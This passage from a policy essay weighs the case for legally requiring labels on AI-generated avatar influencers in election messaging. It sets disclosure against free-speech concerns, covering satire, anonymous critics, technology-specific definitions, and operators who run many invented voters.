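In support of a duty to disclose, Campaign Legal Center argues that people who see an undisclosed paid post are likely to mistake it for the influencer's own opinion. If the influencer is an avatar, they may also mistake the avatar for a real person. The most useful thing a viewer of the racetrack clip could learn is probably that the woman in it does not exist.

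A label would also restrict speech less than a ban. The operator could keep posting the same words, and could stay anonymous because a label saying "this person is AI-generated" does not reveal who made the persona. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political advertisements while removing limits on corporate spending. That decision helps the case for labels, though it concerned who paid for an advertisement, not whether the speaker was real.

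Gardner and Cleland object to laws that define an offence by its technology. They argue that if the definition of AI is narrow, a deceiver can switch to a tool it doesn't cover, and if it is broad, the law may cover ordinary photo editing. They would punish specific kinds of election deception instead. This is a good objection to requiring labels on everything made or edited with AI, but a law could define the deception as presenting an invented person as a real voter. That law would also apply to hired actors like "Drew", who pretended to live in Texas.

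That version creates a different free-speech problem, because people have good reasons to invent speakers. A satirist may want viewers to work out the joke for themselves, and an employee who fears being fired may use a synthetic face to criticise the government. Officials would have to decide which invented people were deceptive, and might pursue their critics first. Real people might also have to prove they exist, because detection software sometimes flags genuine pictures.

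The case for disclosure is strongest when someone runs many invented voters or takes money to do so. One person with a pseudonym has a good claim to privacy, but that claim seems much weaker for a business posing as 300 people. But a law limited to such cases might have changed little in 2026, because the operators were already ignoring TikTok's labelling rule and a regulator would have had to identify them before fining them.
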